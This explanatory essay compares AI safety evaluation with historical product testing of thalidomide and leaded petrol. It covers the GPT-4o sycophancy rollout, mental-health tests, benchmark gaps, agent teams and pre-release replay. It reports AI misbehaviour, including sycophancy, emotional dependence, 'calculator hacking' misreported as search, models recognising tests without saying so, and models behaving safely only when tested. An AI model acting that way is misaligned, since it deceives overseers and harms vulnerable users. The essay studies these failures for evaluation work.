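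The expert testers came closest to detecting the problem. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The faulty update was in use for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. West German pharmacies sold thalidomide for four years, but a drug company cannot replace the pills in people's homes as quickly as OpenAI replaced its model.

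### Was sycophancy an omitted harm?

OpenAI has said that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process. Outside OpenAI, Perez and colleagues had reported in 2022 that larger language models tended to repeat users' opinions back to them.

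In one respect, OpenAI had a weaker defense than Grünenthal, which could point to the common practice of its time. OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy but released a model without checking whether the model followed it.

The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users who set out to do harm, for instance by asking for help with a weapon. They left out sycophancy, which harms users who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI did test for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to block a release.

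Some of the problem was harder to foresee. The changes to training did their damage in combination, and OpenAI wrote that a year earlier it had not seen as many people turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without knowing what might cause it. It underestimated how many people were exposed to the risk of leaning on a chatbot, but the risk itself was not new. Weidinger and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 and 2024 of chatbots fostering unhealthy emotional reliance.

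So the case resembles thalidomide far more than CFCs, at least in how the testers missed the harm. The comparison doesn't cover the size of the harm, because OpenAI's accounts give no estimate of how many people the update hurt or how badly.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to act on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. That last promise may matter most, because it would have applied in April even if no one had identified the fault.

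### Signs of psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional reliance

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Standard release test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | Added October 2025 |
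| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | Already in place |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | Added October 2025 |

These small percentages represent large numbers of people. If ChatGPT had only the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

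These are rough estimates. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. OpenAI accepted some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and it warned that the figures could change substantially as its methods improved.

The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, set them beside estimates from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Those are yearly figures for one country, so they are not directly comparable with weekly figures for ChatGPT's users, but they show that many people would bring such troubles to any product this popular. That is reason enough for evaluators to test for harm to these users, just as the expected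 use of thalidomide in pregnancy was reason enough to test for harm to the fetus.

The new tests also showed problems that the old ones had failed to detect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October 3 version that replaced it. The score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August version | October version |
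|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: user wants instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The August version did much better on self-harm, which OpenAI already had tests for, than on the two harms OpenAI had no tests for. OpenAI launched that version before the new tests existed and ran them on it afterwards, so in effect it served as a positive control.

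The gap is partly due to how OpenAI built the tests. It chose hard cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low first score was expected and does not reflect ordinary conversations. The tests may also overstate the improvement, since OpenAI used the same written definitions of good and bad responses to train the model and to measure it. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

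### What later system cards cover

OpenAI included both new tests in the baseline checks for GPT-5.1, its next model, and reported scores on them again for GPT-5.2. But including a test in these checks does not mean that a model must reach a set score to be released. On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.684, while the faster GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883. OpenAI released both versions. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.915.

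For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals what the user intends. It also tested six categories for users under 18, including emotional reliance. The card reports better results than for the previous model in all six.

The card for Fable 5.1, also released in September 2026, includes user wellbeing among Anthropic's standard tests. It helps to repeat such tests with each model because a new model can do worse than the last. According to the earlier card for Fable 5, Anthropic found that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt in its own app.

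In the card for another 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in the previous model but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both faults is sensible because a model that disagreed with everyone could score well on a test for sycophancy alone.

By late 2026, both companies' cards covered the harms that had become notorious in 2025. It is harder to tell whether they cover the next such harm.

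### What benchmarks and safety reports leave out

Several groups of researchers have checked existing tests against lists of risks. Most of these groups studied benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared public benchmarks with the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Code names 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. The researchers had a language model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities each question tested. In an earlier check on a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

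More than 100,000 questions concerned hallucination, and about 56,000 concerned bias. Only 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and only 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

These numbers cover only public benchmarks. The study did not include the tests that developers run themselves for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Well over half the questions came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions that was not designed to test safety.

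The result for manipulation is more relevant to sycophancy but easy to misread. Prandi and colleagues grouped the items into the Code's four main risks, and 88% of all questions counted towards "harmful manipulation" because that group included hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions dealt directly with manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. The Code's list does not mention sycophancy or emotional reliance, so a developer could have tested all 22 items and still released the April update.

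Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) cover the same four risks in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They ran 1,188 items selected from 19 safety benchmarks on 18 models, and also reworded the items and placed them in simulated working situations. When they counted only each model's worst response to an item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Seven of the nine companies did worst on harmful manipulation, although rewording was also most likely to change the harm being tested in that category.

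Rewording a test makes it harder to pass by luck or memory, but does not add harms that the test left out. The project defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, a definition that does not easily fit a chatbot that flatters one person at a time. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be poorly represented or absent. Of the 21 people who tried the project's public dashboard, 20 reported understanding what a score represented, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent. Anyone who publishes a safety score should expect readers to overlook the harms it does not cover.

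The broadest of these surveys, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people understood the risks they covered.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, tested with prepared questions | 170 |
| Known risks, with a search for new forms of them | 33 |
| Problems documented in research but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 |
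| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Sycophancy before April 2025 fits the third row best, since researchers had described it but OpenAI's release process did not test for it. That row should be the easiest to fill, because evaluators only need to read what other researchers have already found. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks included a statement of which risks they left out.

Developers' own reports give little detail on how they evaluated social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison probably favours the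 outside evaluators, because they were in the sample for having chosen to study one of these subjects. The scores measure how fully people reported a test, not how good the test was.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This could help explain why ChatGPT's release process included tests of user satisfaction before it included tests of sycophancy. The study excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, such as misplaced trust, so it would not have counted a missing sycophancy test as a gap.

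The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and that a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Several developers added harmful manipulation to theirs in 2025. Putting the most catastrophic risks first is reasonable, but a framework that covers only those risks leaves out harms that are less severe for each person and affect many more people.

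### Can anyone list the harms of a general-purpose system?

A developer might object that any list of a chatbot's harms will be incomplete from the start, because people use chatbots for purposes as varied as writing code, settling arguments and talking about their marriages. A fixed list can even do damage, because developers learn to score well on the listed harms and mistake those scores for evidence of general safety.

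The objection is valid, but it does not excuse the April release, because even an incomplete list can include a fault that the developer's own rules prohibit. For harms that are hard to anticipate, researchers have proposed several ways to keep extending the list.

Evaluators can turn incidents into tests. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American database of medical device problems revealed that some devices failed more often for people of certain races, which led to new guidance on whom manufacturers should include in trials. European crash standards for cars came to cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers. In AI, OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases that its models had handled badly. But someone has usually been hurt before the test exists, and a developer can learn only from incidents it notices.

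Open-ended searches can find some faults earlier. Yu and colleagues recommend programs that keep altering prompts until a model misbehaves, language models that write new tests, and simulations in which many AI systems interact. Perez and colleagues' 2022 work on sycophancy, which used language models to write its questions, is one of the few examples credited in the survey with discovering unforeseen risks. But a search is useful only if someone recognises bad behaviour and has the authority to act. In April 2025, OpenAI already had experts doing an open-ended search by trying out the model. They noticed that something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway.

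This is a reason to give people outside the product team the authority to add a test or insist on an answer. Yu and colleagues suggest channels for anyone to submit newly discovered failures, which would then be checked and added to a benchmark. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators within AI companies, under terms agreed in advance that protect their access and independence. Developers would have to publish how they planned to respond to the findings, and unresolved concerns would go to named people responsible for them.

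What outsiders can find also depends on who is chosen. That proposal's minimum programme covers monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and model alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Only alignment is closely related to the harms of April 2025, and an expert in computer security is unlikely to recognise the early signs of mania. Brundage and colleagues define the field more broadly and include "emergent social phenomena", their term for effects that spread across society but are traceable to particular AI systems.

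More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with its work on sensitive conversations in 2025. They wrote ideal answers, rated responses and advised on the approach. If OpenAI had given a few of them the right to add a test, it might have seen the score of 0.273 before releasing GPT-5 that August.

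## Matching the test to real use: leaded petrol in 1926 and AI models today

A test can look for the right harm and still miss it because of population shift, the gap between test conditions and real use. In 1925 American officials tried to avoid this problem by studying leaded petrol in actual use. They examined men who had worked with the fuel for about two years and compared them with similar men who had not. The study was careful, but it could not show what would happen once nearly every car in the country burned leaded petrol and children grew up beside the roads.

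### The deaths at the plants and the conference of May 1925

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Its additive, tetraethyl lead, was most dangerous in concentrated form, and the first people it killed were workers who made or mixed it at Deepwater and Bayway in New Jersey and at Dayton in Ohio. In May 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, put the number of deaths at between 11 and 15, while *Ethyl lead gas history* lists at least 19 at the three sites. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales on May 5, 1925. By then the trade had distributed about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol.

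Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought together scientists, health officials, trade unionists and company representatives. He said his service had lacked the money to study the additive, so the Bureau of Mines had done the government's tests (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

Those tests used animals. The Bureau saw no effect from leaded petrol exhaust as long as it kept carbon monoxide low. But animals that breathed the unburned vapour for long periods stored lead in their bodies. Researchers at Columbia University found that animals also stored lead after absorbing leaded petrol through the skin. Both groups agreed that only human experience under working conditions would show how large the danger was.

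Henderson told the conference that many Americans already carried lead, including house painters, printers and typesetters, who absorbed it at work. A painter might just manage to excrete lead, or store it in his bones, as fast as he absorbed it. He would seem well, but a little more lead from car exhaust could make him ill. Henderson argued that a public health official had to consider the lead already in the painter's body, even if Ethyl could say it was not responsible for it.

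He also roughly calculated that if engines discharged all their lead, a person who spent ten hours a day in heavy city traffic would inhale about half a milligram. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day was almost certain to cause distinct poisoning. On those figures, a person in that traffic who already took in half a milligram a day from another source would reach the poisoning dose.

Joseph Aub of Harvard worried more about exhaust than about handling the fuel, because the people who breathed exhaust could not protect themselves. He calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year. His estimate assumed 15 billion gallons of petrol a year. The 300 million gallons of leaded petrol sold so far, over more than two years, were 2% of that amount.

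### How the committee studied drivers and garage workers

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who were to report by January 1, 1926 if possible. Public money alone would pay for the work. The committee put James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, in charge of the investigation.

According to the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the deadline left time to expose new volunteers and watch them for only a few months, so the investigators expected to learn more from people who had already used the fuel for a long time. They found such people in south-western Ohio, where leaded petrol had first come into general use and some customers were still using their existing stocks of the additive. They examined 252 men.

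| Men examined | Number | Share excreting a raised amount of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | Over 80% |

For the last column, chemists burned samples of the men's faeces and measured the lead in the ash. The table counts men with more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash. Other specialists looked for stippled red blood cells, which have small dots that can be a sign of lead absorption. Doctors also examined each man and measured the strength of his forearm, because lead can weaken the muscles that extend the wrist and fingers.

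One doctor took the men's work histories and gave each man a random number. The other examiners and the laboratory staff did not know which men had used leaded petrol, so their expectations could not influence the results. The men from the two dusty plants served as a positive control, and they showed clear symptoms of lead poisoning even though their exposure had been shorter. The study could therefore detect the kind of lead poisoning that doctors already knew.

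The two groups of drivers were almost identical, and about 12% of each had stippled cells. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol showed more signs of lead than those who handled ordinary petrol, and the most heavily exposed of them excreted the most lead, but none had definite symptoms. Inquiries among local doctors, health officers and labour leaders produced no confirmed case of illness from the fuel.

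Even the men who had used only ordinary petrol carried some lead, as did ten laboratory workers in Washington with no known exposure. The committee treated these amounts as more or less normal. The amounts also supported Henderson's warning, because they suggested that lead from exhaust would add to what people already carried.

The choice of subjects also made the fuel look safer. All 252 were adult men fit enough to work. Anyone lead had made too ill to work would already have left the garage when the doctors arrived.

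### What "no good grounds" covered

William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins, chaired the committee. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that it was regulated. The finding applied only to fuel with no more than one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,500.

The committee acknowledged that it had studied a fairly small number of people for a fairly short time, and warned that if leaded petrol became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us". It said the slight storage of lead it had seen might eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people, or chronic diseases that were harder to recognise. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked Congress for money to continue it.

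Kovarik (2003) found in *Ethyl* that no independent investigation followed. Instead, the Ethyl Corporation paid for decades of research at the University of Cincinnati. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead, and much later Herbert Needleman and others found that the lead had seriously affected children.

The committee could have examined children in Dayton, but it would probably have found little. Leaded petrol had been in use there for about two years, and even men who drove for much of the day had no measurable excess of lead. The exposure that later harmed children did not exist yet. The committee's finding was reasonable for the men it examined, and the serious mistake was continuing to rely on it as the fuel spread. The committee would have done better to set a point at which its finding expired, such as when leaded petrol reached a tenth of national sales, and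 to require that the study be repeated then.

Tests of AI models can differ from real use in similar ways. People may use a model for longer than the testers did, or be much younger or older than the user the testers had in mind. A company may also have several copies work together, or change the product after the tests.

### Short tests and long conversations

*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) notes that most existing evaluations use single questions or short conversations, but a chatbot's sympathy can gradually make a troubled user dependent without any single reply being obviously wrong.

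In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned wanting to die, and so pass a test that stopped after the first reply, yet give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules many messages later.

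The statement came as the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. This is one side's account, and the count can't establish what caused his death, because a chatbot that urges someone to seek help also mentions suicide. But a count that high does mean that his use was very different from a test with one question and one answer.

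Other cases also developed slowly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions one involving the companion app Character.AI that reportedly took several months, and a Belgian case with six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza.

The same study tested open-source models in longer exchanges with a persistently hostile user. At the first turn, 85 to 100% of responses were safe, much as in ordinary benchmarks, but these scores did not reliably predict how a model behaved later. Most users do not attack a chatbot in this way, so the results are better evidence of how long safeguards last under pressure than of how models behave in everyday use.

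*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes closer to everyday use, with 810 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with various mental health vulnerabilities. On average, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, but in some conversations it hardly changed, and in others it worsened and then recovered. The pattern varied with the user's vulnerability and the chatbot.

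Developers have improved on this since 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported OpenAI's figure that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the scores before or after these improvements, so the 50% and 16% figures do not show how often the model still fails.

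Evaluators can make long tests more informative by reporting a score for each stage of the conversation. A single average can hide a late failure if most of the conversations it covers are short.

### Tests that assume a typical adult

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically specified one ideal behaviour for all users, and had begun to add protections for people under 18 as ChatGPT grew. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers generally make the same mistake, testing their systems as if every user were an adult with typical mental abilities. It describes a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug, a danger most adults would have recognised.

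They propose that evaluators consider five things that change with age:

- how well the person understands what the system is and how it can be wrong
- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning the skill that they hand over to it, or trying to keep it
- how much money or authority they can commit on its advice
- how likely it is to replace human company

Williams and Scurrell judge that people over 65 face raised risk on four of the five, more than any other age group. Some find it harder to judge what a system is or to stop using it, and many are lonely, yet they still control their savings and medical decisions. Williams and Scurrell point out that most existing protections are for children, and that no tests are designed for users whose ability to judge the system is declining.

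They have not yet measured whether tests based on their proposed framework find more faults. Some of their examples fit the argument poorly. A finance employee who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with faked colleagues was an adult at work. An insurer allegedly used an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients, who were not using the system themselves. An evaluator who lists only users will overlook these patients, just as they would overlook children who breathed exhaust from other people's cars.

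*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) now provides direct evidence for teenagers. It tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios on subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another model judged the chatbot on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

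The researchers ran each conversation to a chosen point, copied it, and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. In one copy the teenager might accept the chatbot's refusal to recommend a drug, and in another might plead with the chatbot. Since everything before that point was the same, any consistent difference afterwards came from how the teenager reacted.

Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria. With a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and avoid encouraging dependence, they failed 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and for self-harm the figure stayed near 75%. Without that prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage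 points when a teenager pushed back against a limit.

These are failures on individual criteria in difficult scenarios, so they do not mean that 43% of teenagers' conversations go wrong. The researchers also used the chatbots' developer interfaces, which may lack protections found in consumer apps. Clinicians mostly found the simulated teenagers realistic, but real teenagers may behave differently. These limitations affect the comparison between copies less, because both copies have the same chatbot, scenario and simulated teenager.

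Henderson's point about painters applies here. A reply that has little effect on a contented adult may strongly affect someone who is already lonely or suicidal. An evaluator who averages over all users, or tests only with healthy ones, can miss harm concentrated among the most vulnerable.

### One model in the test, a team of agents in use

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work together, each with its own role. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team of copies of itself. Using five Claude models, they gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight coders.

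In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case would be fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it made no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be:

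(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. In a second task, they built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping out misinformation, and these goals also conflicted. The table shows how much lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

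| Model | Sepsis: points lost by the team | News: points lost by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An evaluator could not have predicted either result from the model's solo score, and one who saw a good team result on news would have been wrongly reassured about sepsis.

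Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each agent worked on its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix it when they did.

To see how much these three behaviours explained, the researchers compared safety scores before and after allowing for them. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.039 among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in the news task.

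Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. A similar pattern appeared when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the two software tasks came from earlier work that had already found a gap, so we can't estimate from its numbers how often teams do worse in general. Still, the results show that a developer who expects customers to run teams needs to test teams, on more than one task and in the arrangement customers will use.

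### When the product changes after the test

The 1926 verdict applied to one recipe for petrol. AI products change more often than fuel does, and a small change can matter. In the SAFE-Teen study, changing the system prompt but not the model cut the failure rate by more than 40%. Businesses that build on a developer's model write their own system prompts, so their customers may get behaviour that the developer never tested. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can retrain the model, and the original test results may no longer apply.

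Developers also change their own products. In May 2026 OpenAI described giving ChatGPT short notes about worrying things a user had said in earlier conversations. The notes improved safety in OpenAI's tests, as intended, but they also gave the chatbot information it had not had in earlier tests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. The researchers could not separate the causes, which may include new system prompts and changes in what users asked for. Whatever the causes, a test result from launch day can go out of date before the next model arrives.

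A product can also stay the same while its use changes, as when doctors began giving DES, a drug for menopause, to pregnant women. A test report therefore needs to state both the configuration tested and the uses covered, so evaluators can repeat the relevant tests when either changes.

### Replaying real conversations before release

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to make tests more like real use. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Other AI models then check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new ones. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often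 the model will misbehave once released, which OpenAI can later check against real conversations.

OpenAI's approach resembles that of the 1926 committee, which also preferred the experience of existing users to artificial experiments. OpenAI's approach has the advantage that the unreleased model's bad responses don't reach the user.

The researchers tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the real results, although the forecasts used a correction to the method that was made after the model's release.

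The most useful forecast for a release decision is whether a problem will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a problem involving forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. The usual test did not measure other kinds of problems. Across all the tracked problems that changed this much, the replays were right 84% of the time.

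The replays also gave fair estimates of how common each problem would be. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a problem that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search, and found 35.2.

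For GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, mainly because many rates had barely moved. They beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 problems, including 8 of the 11 problems whose rates had changed substantially. So the method is most useful as a warning of change.

Most of the largest errors arose because the tools and software in the replays did not work exactly as they did in the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this mismatch the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less over this period, but the models studied were successive versions of one family, with broadly similar uses.

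Replays were also hard to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It recognised nearly all the conventional tests.

The method works less well for outsiders, who cannot see private conversations. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. That is still accurate enough to give an outside evaluator a rough idea of which problems are common.

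Several kinds of use remain out of reach:

- The main study left out business accounts, products built by other companies, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.
- The new model writes only one reply, so a replay cannot show how its own earlier replies would have influenced the user over a long conversation. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned faults visible in a single reply.
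- OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that change. In a separate trial, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a model trying to tell real sessions from replays did no better than chance. The researchers could therefore test an unreleased agent without running it on live systems.

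But old conversations cannot show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not detected. Because only a limited group had access and was being monitored, OpenAI could suspend the model, write new tests based on the failures and restore access later. Howell's committee had also wanted monitoring to continue as the use of leaded petrol spread, but neither the committee nor the Surgeon General could suspend sales.

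## When the product can tell that it is being tested

CFC-12 affected a guinea pig the same way in a laboratory chamber as it would have in a kitchen. An AI model, however, can sometimes tell, or at least guess, that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than in ordinary use, it will look safer than it is, even if the evaluators test for the right harms and closely copy real use. This is where the comparison between AI models and the five older products is weakest, because none of those products could respond to being tested.

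Volkswagen's diesel cars are the nearest industrial parallel to an AI model that can tell it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but a developer can train an AI model to behave differently during tests without meaning to.

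IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a controlled experiment in which models learned to behave safely under test conditions and unsafely in what looked like real use. The researchers planted the loophole that led to this behavior, so the experiment shows that such behavior can arise but not how often it does.

### How often models recognise a test

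Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, covers three things that are easy to confuse. A model may state that it is being tested, it may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, and it may act differently because it believes it is being tested. Only the change in behaviour makes a test result misleading, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Early research found that models can often recognise tests when asked. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models could also often tell what a test was for. GPT-5.2 later recognised nearly all the conventional tests in OpenAI's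 replay study. But the question itself suggests to the model that it may be looking at a test, so these results don't show how often a model considers that possibility unprompted.

To check whether a model can tell that it is being tested, evaluators read the reasoning it writes while it works. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that a second measurement suggested the opposite, and that Anthropic seemed confident the second one was wrong.

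Evaluators who read a model's written reasoning will also miss some cases. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised tests but did not always say so in writing. OpenAI has seen an increase in a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it might be graded or overseen, beyond the scenario in the task. The increase appeared in tests of ability, tests of alignment and games. OpenAI warned that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

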